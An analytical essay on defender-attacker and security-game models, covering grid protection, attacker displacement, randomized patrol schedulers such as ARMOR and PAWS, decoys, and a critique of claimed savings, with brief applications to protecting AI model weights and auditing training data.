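Suppose a town lies along a 12-mile road, with calls equally likely anywhere on it. The best place for a single garage is mile 6, which makes the average trip 3 miles. The best places for two garages are miles 3 and 9, which make it 1.5 miles. If the town has already built at mile 6, the best place for a second garage is mile 10, and the average trip is 2 miles, a third longer than with garages at miles 3 and 9. A town that expects the money for a second garage next year might do better to start at mile 3, though its average trip would be 3.75 miles for a year.

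The town has no adversary, so this is a problem with lists in general, and it also arises in defender-attacker models. In the earlier subway city, the stations are worth 10, 8, 6 and 5, and the largest needs two guard teams. If there are three attacks and the city has three teams, it does best to guard the stations worth 8, 6 and 5 and lose 10. With a fourth team, it should guard the stations worth 10, 8 and 6 and lose 5, so it no longer guards the smallest station.

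### The power-grid experiment

Brown and colleagues measured how much a sensible-looking defense rule can cost. They used a standard test grid from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with 48 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) and 69 power lines in two areas, A and B. The attacker could cut four lines, and the defender could make eight lines invulnerable. Two lines on the same towers counted as one target for the attacker. For simplicity, they let the attacker hit only lines, held demand constant and priced each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at $1,000.

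They first found the worst attack on the undefended grid. Then they solved the full trilevel model to find the best eight lines to protect. Finally, they applied a natural rule of thumb, protecting every line in the worst attack and then choosing the rest of the eight as well as possible.

| Defense | Lines protected | Attacker's best response | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | A18, A21, A23, A26 | $915,023 |
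| Optimal | A18, A23, A32-1, A33-1, B21, B23, B27, B28 | A11, A12-1, B11, B12-1 | $421,028 |
| Worst attack first | A18, A21, A23, A26, A27, A28, B21, B28 | A12-1, B18, B23, B26 | $538,192 |

The rule of thumb costs almost 28 percent more than the optimal plan, with the same number of protected lines.

The optimal plan protects only two of the four lines in the original attack, A18 and A23, because the damage came from losing all four together. The attacker can still cut A21 and A26 along with any two other unprotected lines, but no attack against this plan causes a loss of more than $421,028. The attacker reaches that maximum by cutting A11, A12-1, B11 and B12-1 instead, so also protecting A21 and A26 would not lower the worst-case loss, even if it were free.

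In the rule-of-thumb plan, those two lines used up protections that other lines needed. The plan left out B23, which the optimal plan covers. The attacker cut B23, B18 and B26, the area B counterparts of three of the four lines in the original attack. The planner had protected area A against that attack, but most of it still worked in area B.

The 28 percent probably understates the harm the rule would do in practice, because the model chose the planner's other four lines optimally, which a planner relying on rules of thumb would be unlikely to do. However, the result comes from one small test grid with one attack size and one budget, and Brown and colleagues could not yet solve the trilevel model for a full-scale grid. The experiment is also only an indirect test of threat × vulnerability × consequence, because the rule it tests is more sophisticated. That rule starts from an intelligent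 attacker's best plan, but it fails because the planner doesn't consider what the attacker would do next.

### Evidence that attackers switch

Anticipating the attacker's response matters much less if real attackers stay with their first choice. The best-known evidence that they change targets or methods comes from airports. US airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

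In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) estimated how six policies changed the pattern of transnational terrorism. They used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model in which the level of each kind of attack can depend on past levels of the others. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a place and hold hostages there) all increased. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run and increased assassinations. According to the University of Alabama, Enders found that other logistically complex attacks replaced hijackings about one for one.

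They also found that some kinds of attack are complements, meaning that a policy that reduces one tends to reduce the other. Metal detectors reduced incidents involving diplomats as well as hijackings. A bilevel model in which the attacker always carries out a fixed number of attacks can't produce that result, because every attack prevented in one place is carried out in another.

Later reviews give the finding weaker support. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluated programs, reports a pooled estimate that tighter airport security led to about 6.8 more non-hijacking attacks per unit of time. It had no statistically significant effect on the total number of hijackings and other attacks. That result is consistent with attackers switching completely to other kinds of attack, but also with a modest decline in total attacks that the data are too noisy to detect. A systematic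 review summarized by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures and described displacement from airport security only as a possibility.

We also can't judge whether the metal detectors were worth buying by counting attacks, because a kidnapping counts the same as the hijacking of a full aircraft. Attackers who switch have usually been pushed to an option they liked less, so the total harm may fall even if the number of attacks doesn't. In the port example, complete switching still left a saving of $3 million. The evidence is still a strong reason not to credit a measure with every attack it prevents at the protected target.

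### The dispute with probabilistic risk analysis

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment to analyze accidents in nuclear reactors and similar systems. An analyst draws a tree of possible events, gives each branch a probability, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US national laboratories proposed using it to assess terrorism risk.

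The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents by risk in its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions, such as which target and pathogen to choose, much as they would for an equipment failure. DHS asked the National Research Council to review the work, and the review committee's 2008 report found mathematical errors and needless complexity. The committee's main objection was that DHS had used the probabilities of an adversary's choices as inputs, when the analysis should have produced them. It advised against using the assessment for any decision until DHS had fixed the problems.

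The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes three replacements that the committee proposed. The smallest change keeps the event tree but assumes that terrorists choose the branch with the most expected damage at each of their decisions. The other two are a game-theoretic model and a trilevel defender-attacker-defender model. Gerald Brown, who co-wrote the power-grid paper, sat on the committee and co-wrote the appendix on the trilevel model, so at least one member had a stake in the alternative.

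In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), all members of the committee, imagine applying the method to the September 11 attacks. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to aircraft as the weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. A small number for one scenario is not a mistake in itself, since there are a great many scenarios and their risks add up. The mistake is that the experts' guesses would have ignored how well each choice served the terrorists' aims.

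The Department of Homeland Security replied in a notice that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions. Parnell and colleagues thought the changes in the 2008 edition would not have altered the committee's findings. In 2010 Ezell and colleagues defended the approach in *Risk Analysis*, arguing that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They wrote that every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorists and natural hazards do not differ fundamentally in this respect.

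That is hard to fault as a statement about probability. An analyst could estimate a separate threat for each possible defense, and the formula would then give correct answers. The National Academies committee accepted that experts can assess an adversary's decisions, but only if they take into account everything the adversary would, which it called a daunting task. In the power-grid problem, there are more than eight billion ways to choose 8 lines out of 69, too many for any panel to estimate how attackers would respond to each. A defender-attacker model calculates the response from the attacker's aims and resources, which requires far fewer estimates.

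Brown and Cox also object that attackers act on what they know, which may be more than the defender knows. In their example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has a 60 percent chance. With no defense, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can defend heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths if that plan succeeds to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths if either succeeds to 200,000. The table gives the expected deaths.

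| Defense | Attacker can't test the plans first | Attacker can find out whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

A conventional analyst expects the attacker to choose plan B, which is more likely to succeed, and defends against it. That is the wrong defense if the attacker can research plan B in advance, because four times in ten the attacker learns that B would fail and switches to plan A, which is undefended. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which here means choosing the light defense against both plans because it has the smallest loss in the worse of the two cases.

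A risk analyst can fairly reply that ordinary methods handle this example if the analyst is willing to estimate the probability that the attacker can test plan B. The light defense leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker can't test the plan and 36,000 fewer if the attacker can, so it has the lower expected loss only if that probability is above 62.5 percent. Brown and Cox agree that decision trees can model what an attacker may learn. The disagreement is therefore narrower than their title suggests, and is about whether anyone can estimate such things well enough. Brown and Cox are very pessimistic, citing research in which experts' forecasts of political events were slightly worse than random guesses. But defender-attacker models also need experts to estimate the consequences of each attack and the attacker's resources.

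Ezell also objected that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at the scale of real terrorism analysis. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so the examples do refute the formula as a general rule, but they can't show that a bilevel model of bioterrorism would be any good.

### When fixed attack frequencies are a fair approximation

Brown and Cox accept conventional risk analysis for earthquakes, tornadoes and equipment failures, which don't react to defenses. It can also work for deliberate attacks if the defense doesn't change what the attackers do enough to matter. This happens when an attacker has a grudge against one target, when a measure reduces the appeal of every target by the same proportion, or when the attacker's favorite target remains the favorite after the defender has protected it. In Brown and Cox's example, suppose that research could only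 move the attacker's estimate for plan B from 60 percent to 40 or 80, and for plan A from 30 percent to 25 or 35. The attacker would choose B whatever the research found, and the conventional recommendation to defend against B would be correct.

A planner can check whether assuming fixed attack frequencies leads to a worse choice of defense, without solving a bilevel program. The planner takes the defense that the scores recommend, works out which target an attacker would then prefer, and recalculates the loss with the attackers moved there. The assumption is harmless if the recommended defense still beats the alternatives. In the port example it doesn't, because it saves only $3 million once all attackers switch targets, while the broad measure saves $9.5 million.

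The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the attackers all leave for the rail hub, a port authority responsible only for the port has no remaining risk, rather than the $6 million its score predicts. The region gains very little because it also has to pay for damage at the hub.

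## Random and hidden protection

In the models so far, the defender protects a fixed set of targets and the attacker can see which ones. But many real defenses move around. A guard can stand at a different door each day, so an attacker who has watched the building for months may know the guard's habits without knowing where the guard is today. The Stackelberg security game models this situation.

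### How a security game works

In a security game, a defender has too few resources, such as guards or inspectors, to protect every target. When the attacker hits a target, each side's payoff depends on which target it is and whether it is covered. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the game need not be zero-sum.

The defender decides how often to use each possible assignment of resources to targets. These frequencies determine each target's coverage, the probability that it is protected on a given day. The attacker then picks the target with the highest expected payoff. In *AI for Social Impact*, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) pessimistically assume that the attacker knows these probabilities, though not that day's assignment. Airport police, air marshals and the US Coast Guard have used schedules computed this way.

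Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, worth 10 and 5 to both attacker and defender, and attacks on a guarded target fail. If the guard always protects the more valuable target, the attacker can hit the other one and the defender loses 5. If the guard instead protects the more valuable target with probability c and the other target the rest of the time, the expected loss is 10(1 − c) from an attack on the more valuable target and 5c from an attack on the other.

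| Probability of guarding the larger target | Expected loss there | Expected loss at the smaller target | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 2.50 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 4/5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Raising c lowers one loss and raises the other, so the worst case is smallest where the two are equal. Setting 10(1 − c) = 5c gives c = 2/3 and a loss of 3.33, which leaves the attacker indifferent between the targets. The odds matter as much as the randomness, since guarding each target half the time is no better than always guarding the more valuable one.

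The same reasoning works for longer lists of targets. If protection prevents the whole loss, a target worth v gets coverage 1 − E/v, where E is the worst-case loss, and a target worth less than E gets none. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) proves a more general version of this formula. In the subway city with stations worth 10, 8, 6 and 5 and two guard teams, the coverages are about 66, 58, 44 and 32 percent. The loss from one attack falls from 6 under the best fixed defense to 3.38. The calculation is also easier than for a fixed defense, because each station's protection can be any number between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program.

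In the two-target example, the random guard lowers the defender's average loss but leaves the larger target open one day in three. With the fixed guard, the defender never loses more than 5. A company that could not survive losing its most valuable asset might reasonably prefer the fixed guard.

### The policy, the assignment and the measure

A defender can separately reveal or hide the policy (how often each target gets protection), today's assignment, and the existence of a protective measure.

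Publishing the policy does not increase the expected loss in the two-target example, because 3.33 is already the loss against an attacker who knows the policy. Leaking each day's assignment doubles the expected loss to 6.67, because the attacker takes 5 on the two days in three when the guard is at the larger target and 10 on the other days. The loss is only 5 if the guard never moves. With these odds, random guarding beats fixed guarding only if the attacker learns the assignment less than half the time.

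Attackers may also see part of an assignment and work out the rest. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two guards and four targets. If the attacker hits target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if it is guarded and loses 2 if it is not. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 if the target is guarded and loses 1 if it is not. The game is zero-sum, and the defender can expect to break even if nothing leaks. The example then lets the attacker see whether target 1 is guarded.

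| Schedule | Defender's expected result |
|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2 two thirds of the time, 3 and 4 otherwise | −1.33 |
| Same coverage for each target, spread over all six pairs | −0.89 |
| Guard 1 always, with 2 on 5/9 of days and 3 or 4 on 2/9 each | −0.33 |

Under the top schedule, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are unguarded. Spreading the same coverage over more pairs makes seeing that guard less informative. Under the best schedule, seeing the guard gives the attacker no information, because target 1 always has a guard and only the coverage of targets the attacker can't see is random.

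*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) argues that some correlation of this kind is unavoidable when resources are limited, because a guard in one place cannot be in another. It proposes drawing schedules with as much randomness as possible. Information leaks also make the best schedule much harder to find. Xu and colleagues show that a key step in the standard solution method becomes NP-hard even in the simplest security games.

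### Hidden measures on the Yuma border

Hiding the existence of a measure can have a much larger effect than hiding its assignment, at least at first. Brown and colleagues used their border-crossing model to decide where the border patrol should put its equipment around Yuma, Arizona, to catch an infiltrator.

| Measures added | Known to the infiltrator? | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
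| None | n/a | 0.04 |
| One checkpoint, one observation post, two road patrols, sensors on up to 15 road segments, one helicopter | Yes | 0.07 |
| The same, with a second checkpoint | Yes | 0.11 |
| One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks | No | 0.60 |

With no added measures, the infiltrator's best route runs through downtown Yuma. The hidden measures work so well because the infiltrator still takes that route and meets the sensors and roadblocks there. Brown and colleagues call the absolute probabilities questionable but the relative results plausible. The rows also differ in equipment, so the gap between 0.11 and 0.60 does not isolate the effect of secrecy.

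They warn that the game repeats and that the infiltrator "will eventually catch on to the ruse." Detection could then fall as far as 0.04, the level on the best route before the patrol added anything. Over 80 crossings, the larger visible set would detect 8.8 crossings on average. The hidden set would match that if the surprise worked on the first 10 crossings and detection then fell to 0.04. On these numbers, the hidden set detects more if the surprise lasts for more than one crossing in eight.

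Brown and colleagues suggest that zero-sum game theory may be the right tool for repeated crossings. The patrol would move its roadblocks at random and assume that infiltrators know this. The probability of detection would be at most 0.60 and probably much lower, but it would not fall over time, because the only thing left for infiltrators to learn would be that day's locations.

### When it helps to be seen

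A defender who commits to a policy announces it, or lets attackers observe it, and then sticks to it. Korzhyk and colleagues compare commitment with a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side sees the other's choice and neither could do better by changing only its own. If attackers break ties in the defender's favor, committing to the best policy is never worse for the defender than a Nash equilibrium, because the defender could commit to the equilibrium policy.

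If the attacker hits one target and each guard can cover any single target, the best policy to announce is also an equilibrium policy when the attacker can't observe it. The guard in the two-target example should therefore spend two thirds of the time at the larger target, whether or not the attacker can observe the policy.

This can change when the attacker hits several targets. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the defender has one guard for three targets, and the attacker hits two.

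| Target | Defender's loss if guarded | Defender's loss if unguarded | Attacker's gain if guarded | Attacker's gain if unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive target | 10 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Each of the other two | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Guarding the sensitive target reduces the defender's loss by only 1 if the attacker hits it anyway. If the attacker can't see the policy, the defender never guards that target, the attacker always hits it, and the expected loss is 12.5. If the attacker can see the policy, the defender guards the sensitive target just over two thirds of the time. That makes it slightly less attractive than the others, so the attacker avoids it and the expected loss is about 5. Guarding that target helps almost entirely by deterring attackers, which only works if they know about it.

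Korzhyk and colleagues also generated random games with ten targets. With a single attack, the best announced policy was an equilibrium policy in more than 94 percent of games, even when each guard had to cover a fixed group of targets. With two or three attacks, the best announced policy was often not an equilibrium policy, so the defender had to know whether attackers were watching before choosing one.

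Deterrence of this kind also depends on attackers believing that the defender will follow the policy. Once attackers switch targets, the defender is tempted to move the guard to the new ones. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the usual answer that a defender who chooses how to act every day can build a reputation for a random policy. That argument is weaker when attackers rarely test the defender or can hardly observe it.

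### When it helps to hide

Secrecy can outperform commitment even against an attacker who knows that the defender is keeping secrets. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues) describes a police station that has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the other half. It protects three districts, where an unguarded attack causes losses of 12, 12 and 2. With one unit, the police split it between the two large districts and expect to lose 6. With two units that the attacker can see, they also give the small district some coverage, and the expected loss is 1.5.

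Now suppose the police disguise the second unit whenever they have one. The attacker always sees a single unit and can't tell whether there is a second, so the large districts remain the better targets. On two-unit days the police can fully guard both large districts and lose nothing. On one-unit days they still lose 6. This secrecy should last longer than the Yuma ruse, because the attacker already knows there is a second unit half the time.

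The advantage disappears if the two sides' interests are less opposed. Guo and colleagues change one payoff so that the police gain 8 by catching the attacker in the small district. With two visible units, the attacker now goes to the small district, and the police expect to gain 0.5, compared with 0 if they hide a unit. Guo and colleagues also varied how closely the payoffs were opposed in random games, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (zero-sum). Hiding did better on average only when this value was above a threshold between 0.90 and 0.95.

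The conflict between an AI developer and a thief who wants its weights is fairly close to zero-sum, since the developer loses roughly what the thief gains. It is further from zero-sum when the attacker is a customer who wants a cheap imitation of the model, or a vandal who would be content with any target. Against these attackers, a visible defense that diverts them somewhere harmless may be worth more.

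### Decoys

Decoys, such as fake servers and fake passwords that no legitimate user would touch, are computer security's version of the hidden roadblock. In a trial run by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, 90 percent of the 121 organizations preferred not to advertise their decoys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. That may be a mistake, because the Centre also cited evidence that attackers who know about decoys become less confident. It warned that badly configured decoys can give a false sense of security and even let attackers in.

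Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment on more than 130 professional penetration testers, people whom companies pay to break into their systems. *The Tularosa study* describes how the researchers varied whether a test network contained decoys and whether they mentioned decoys to the testers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* reports that the testers' behavior changed most when decoys were present and the testers had been warned about them. This supports announcing that decoys exist but hiding where they are. The testers were not criminals with something to gain or lose, so the size of the effect on real attackers is less certain.

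### Which defenses a developer can randomize

Randomizing spreads a scarce resource, such as staff time, over more targets than it could cover at once. It suits measures that a developer can easily move between targets from one day to the next.

| Measure | Can the developer vary it? | What to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Log review | Yes, by choosing which accounts or systems get a close reading | Today's selection |
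| Audits of training data | Yes, by choosing which samples and contributors to check | Today's selection |
| Physical inspections | Yes, by time and place | The schedule |
| Decoys | Yes, by moving them | Their locations |
| Built hardening, such as isolated networks or hardware limits on outgoing data | No | Any known weak points |

Switching off a control on random days would save almost nothing, because the developer has already paid to build it. A developer could randomly choose which system to harden first, but the choice would stay the same for years, which gives attackers plenty of time to discover it.

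Audits of training data are a good candidate for randomizing. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose treating these audits as a security game, because attackers can shift a model's outputs by corrupting 1 to 5 percent of the human preference data used to train it. They doubt that attackers could observe the whole audit policy, but recommend planning as if part of it will leak, because contributors can partly learn whose work gets rechecked.

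Random checks can also work better when combined with built-in controls, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the developer reviews the logs of a random tenth of its servers each day. A thief who can copy everything from one server in a day escapes review 90 percent of the time. If a hardware limit allows only 100 gigabytes a day to leave, the theft takes 20 days, and the chance of escaping every review falls to 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If reviewers notice the theft only half the time when they check the right server, the thief's chance is about 36 percent. An insider who can see the review list in advance would be much more likely to escape, so the developer should choose the servers late and tell as few people as possible.

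## What the record in infrastructure protection shows

Researchers have applied defender-attacker models to infrastructure for more than two decades. They have produced dozens of studies and a handful of tools that security agencies have used. Almost nobody has measured how those tools affected the number or severity of attacks.

### The Naval Postgraduate School studies

The largest collection of studies comes from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, where Brown and colleagues worked with military officers who were students. By 2006 the literature included about 70 case studies and more than 20 theses, on subjects such as rail networks, water systems, sea routes and attacks on public events. In a typical case study, officers formed a red team, a group that plans an attack to expose weaknesses. The researchers set a hypothetical but realistic scenario, the officers collected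 data from public sources only, and together they built and solved a model of the system. These sources often contained everything they needed to plan a devastating attack.

One red team studied the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which then held 700 million barrels of crude oil in underground caverns, about two months' supply for the country. The team modeled the Louisiana section, where pipelines and pumping stations connect two storage sites to four refineries, four ports and 14 export pipelines. They assumed a national emergency in which the country needs as much oil as possible, so they measured the loss from an attack as the drop below maximum output. They then used an attacker-defender model to find the worst attack of each size, first on the undefended section and then under two proposed defenses.

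| Defense | Result of the worst attacks |
|---|---|
| None | Destroying two components, the storage sites, stops all output |
| Protect a "backbone" of core components | The attacker must destroy at least seven other components before output drops below half |
| Guard everything within 10 miles of each storage site | Three quarters of capacity survives any conceivable number of attacks |

The importance of the storage sites looks obvious once the model has picked them out. The backbone is harder to spot because its components matter for what they connect, linking both storage sites to many parts of the network that can normally replace one another. The security zones offer the stronger guarantee, but Brown and colleagues don't give a cost for either defense, so their results don't show which is the better purchase. The network was small enough for a trilevel model, which could have searched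 every defense within a budget, but they used the simpler model to imitate analysts who are just starting to explore a problem.

Across the case studies, road networks were very robust and fuel pipelines highly fragile, with most other systems in between. Efficient supply chains were also fragile because companies had removed the spare routes. Moving some surge capacity elsewhere could sometimes fix this at almost no cost. The worst attacks sometimes did not target the components that a search for single points of failure would flag. In the power-grid experiment from the same body of work, a sensible rule of thumb cost almost 28 percent more than the best plan.

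These results all come from models. The red teams estimated capacities from public data and the attacks were imaginary, so the studies can't show that a real attacker would have found the worst attack. Their one solid part is the model of how the system operates. Grid operators may solve power-flow models like the one in the grid experiment thousands of times a day to check that the grid can survive the loss of any one component. AI developers have no model as well tested for predicting how far a break-in would spread through their systems.

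Two related models became part of planning systems. One chooses positions for ships and ground units that carry antimissile missiles. The other treats the United States as the attacker and searches for the embargoes, sanctions or strikes that would most delay another country's nuclear weapons program. Planners evidently found the models usable, but Brown and colleagues report no results from using them.

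### Three patrol schedulers

Security games, which randomize the protection of targets, are the tools with the longest record of use. CREATE, a research center at the University of Southern California that the Department of Homeland Security funds, developed three of them for American security agencies.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using the ARMOR software in August 2007. It drew up random schedules for checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog patrols inside the terminals. Its designers consulted airport safety experts at length to set the payoffs. They based the value of each terminal on the number of people an attack might kill, using data on how many passengers were in each part of the airport at different times of day. Officers could override a schedule, and the software warned them if their changes made it noticeably less random, according to *Deployed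 ARMOR Protection* (2008).

The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights, adopted a related tool called IRIS in 2009. It has far more flights to cover than marshals. Scheduling is harder than at the airport because each marshal's flights must form a round trip, so assigning a marshal to one flight limits which others that marshal can protect.

People who schedule the US Coast Guard's port patrol boats by hand tend to fall into patterns that an observer can learn. The PROTECT system randomizes the patrols while sending more of them to valuable sites. According to Defense Media Network, the project team looked at every port in the country and chose Boston for the first test because of its simple, constrained geography and its mix of critical infrastructure. A later version also scheduled escorts for ferries in New York, Boston and Houston. Ferries are harder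 to protect than buildings because they move, and an attacker can strike at any point along the route.

The published evaluations of these tools are limited. Perrault and colleagues, some of whom designed the tools, report that Los Angeles airport police seized significantly more guns and drugs after adopting ARMOR. The Coast Guard found that PROTECT made its patrols less predictable and reported more illicit activity in the port with no additional boats. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the air marshals, evaluated IRIS independently of its designers and found it useful, but Perrault and colleagues give no figures from that evaluation.

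More seizures suggest that the random checkpoints worked better than the old ones at catching people carrying contraband. However, the police compared one period with another, so an increase in smuggling could also have raised the number of seizures. Most of the people they caught were also unlike the attackers in the model, because a traveler with a gun in the car has probably not spent weeks watching where the police set up, as a terrorist might.

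### Too few attacks to count

Serious attacks on any one target are too rare for attack counts to show directly whether a schedule works. Suppose an airport could expect one attack every 50 years and a new schedule cut that to one every 100 years. The chance of a decade without an attack would rise from 82 percent to 90 percent. A decade without a serious attack at Los Angeles airport is therefore very weak evidence for ARMOR, because it would be nearly as likely if the schedule did nothing.

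Poaching is frequent enough to provide data on where attacks happen. Rangers in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda remove more than a thousand snares a year, though at one point only 60 rangers covered almost 4,000 square kilometers. PAWS, another tool from Perrault and colleagues, plans patrols for such rangers. It divides a park into one-kilometer squares and uses past patrol records, animal density, land cover and slope to predict where poachers will set snares. A mixed-integer linear program then plans the patrols expected to find the most snares, given that rangers must start and finish at their post and can walk only so far. Here the data largely replace the expert estimates of payoffs. But the records are incomplete, because a square with no recorded snares may still contain some if patrols there were careless or infrequent.

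Field tests of the predictions went well. In Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda, rangers visited two rarely patrolled areas that the model had marked as likely hotspots. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91 percent of past months. In a longer test, rangers spent eight months patrolling 27 areas, some that the model rated high-risk and some low-risk, instead of choosing where to patrol as they usually did. They found ten times as many snares per kilometer walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones.

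These tests show that rangers can use the model to find snares. They provide less evidence about the part of PAWS that resembles a defender-attacker model, which allows for poachers changing their behavior in response to patrols. Rangers in Malaysia tried planned routes that took account of difficult terrain and found several signs of human and animal activity, but Perrault and colleagues don't compare these results with those of ordinary patrols. Finding more snares should save animals, though none of these tests measured how many animals poachers killed.

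The best direct test of a randomized schedule involved a much less serious offense, fare evasion on the Los Angeles rail system. The same research program's first patrol schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept delaying officers, and once an officer fell behind, the rest of the schedule was useless. The researchers rebuilt the model to allow for interruptions. In a 2013 comparison over 21 days, officers using the new schedules caught significantly more fare evaders than the usual patrols did.

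Unlike the airport and port evaluations, this comparison had plenty of offenders and an alternative schedule running under similar conditions. It supports the claim that game-theoretic schedules can catch more people than ordinary ones. But catching more evaders is different from deterring them, and a fare evader has much less reason than a terrorist or a spy to study the patrols.

### The $100 million figure

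Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million. The claim rests on two benefit-cost analyses by researchers from CREATE and their collaborators. Milind Tambe, one of Kim's co-authors, led the team that built ARMOR.

Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, estimated large net benefits for airport patrols and for the assignment of air marshals to international flights. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019) covers ten research products for the Coast Guard, with a median total net value of about $385 million and a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of $54 million to $877 million. About two thirds of that total comes from a model that predicts coastal flooding and has nothing to do with games, while ARMOR and PROTECT together account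 for about a sixth.

von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, list results for each tool, in 2017 dollars.

| Tool | Cost ($ million) | Median net benefit ($ million) | Main source of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | 1.1 | 29.0 | Lower police staffing costs |
| PROTECT | 0.7 | 35.5 | Estimated reduction in vulnerability |
| IRIS | 1.8 | 529.8 | Probably estimated risk reduction |

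The three net benefits total about $594 million, and IRIS, the air marshals' system, accounts for 89 percent of that. Without IRIS, the total is $64.5 million, so the claim of more than $100 million depends on including it.

ARMOR's benefit is the easiest to trace. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (Maya, 2019) itemizes it. Before ARMOR, the airport's checkpoints and patrols needed four teams, which cost $5.4 million a year at regular pay. With ARMOR they needed two. Counting a quarter of the work as overtime, this saves about $3.03 million a year. Extra seizures of drugs and weapons add $145,000 a year. Over ten years the benefits total $31.8 million, about 95 percent of it from savings on police pay. The total doesn't include any value for averted attacks.

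One of the smaller entries looks wrong, because Maya values 15 extra drug seizures a year at $1,000 each, which is $15,000, but enters $130,000. Correcting it would reduce the total by less than 4 percent. The total depends far more on halving the number of teams. Maya describes ARMOR's benefit as a cost saving "with the same risk level", which assumes that two teams on a random schedule protect the airport as well as four did before. Maya's sensitivity chart varies the share of overtime, the years of use and the value of seizures, but not that assumption. If the airport had needed three teams to stay as safe, the net benefit over ten years would have been about $15.6 million, roughly half the base estimate.

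PROTECT's benefit is an estimate of harm avoided. For ferries in New York Harbor, *Risk-Informed Benefit–Cost Analysis for Homeland Security R&D* (Thrift and von Winterfeldt, 2021) reports that analysts scaled the probability of an attack from worldwide records of attacks on ferries, used expert judgment and models for the chance of success, and based the losses on past attacks and passenger numbers. The estimate uses the same threat × vulnerability × consequence score, so it leaves out any added harm if better patrols made terrorists switch from ferries to other targets. When the analysts made the estimate, four of the ten years it covered were still in the future.

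The title of Farrow and von Winterfeldt's paper suggests that IRIS, which schedules air marshals, is the security-enhancing technology, since ARMOR is the cost-saving one. Most of the $530 million would then be an estimate of reduced risk. Farrow and von Winterfeldt acknowledge large uncertainty about risk reduction, but argue that an analyst who assumes rationality can value a relative increase in security without knowing the absolute level. In economic models of this kind, assuming rationality usually means assuming that the agency was already buying a sensible amount of security, so its budget reveals what security is worth. Critics dispute whether the air marshal program is worth its budget. If it is not, a better schedule is worth less than the calculation implies.

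About $30 million in police pay at Los Angeles airport is the only documented saving of money that a government agency would otherwise have spent. It depends on two teams being as effective as four. The other savings are mostly the estimated value of attacks that did not happen.

The choice of tools and analysts probably also pushed the estimates up. CREATE both developed and evaluated these tools with DHS funding, although outside reviewers judged the analyses favorably. Coast Guard staff chose the ten products from about 200, picking those they thought agencies were likely to adopt and benefit from. The CREATE team analyzed 25 research products in all and found that benefits exceeded costs every time. The method would be more convincing if it had also been tried on failures.

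A DHS inspector general examined the use of air marshals at the southwestern border between 2019 and 2023 and criticized the TSA for not setting measurable goals for the marshals' ordinary work, according to FEDweek's *IG Questions Value of Deploying Air Marshals for Border Service*. Without such goals, an agency can't easily tell whether one flight schedule protects passengers better than another.

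### Are the tools still in use?

It is hard to tell whether these systems are still in use. Perrault and colleagues wrote in 2020 that IRIS was still in use and that airport police had used ARMOR for ten years. Maya's calculation covers the original ARMOR software from 2008 to 2013 and an upgraded version from 2014 to 2017, which suggests that its use ended around 2017. CREATE (2025) still lists the airport police, the air marshals and the Coast Guard as current users of versions of ARMOR, but this is a developer's fact sheet and may be out of date.

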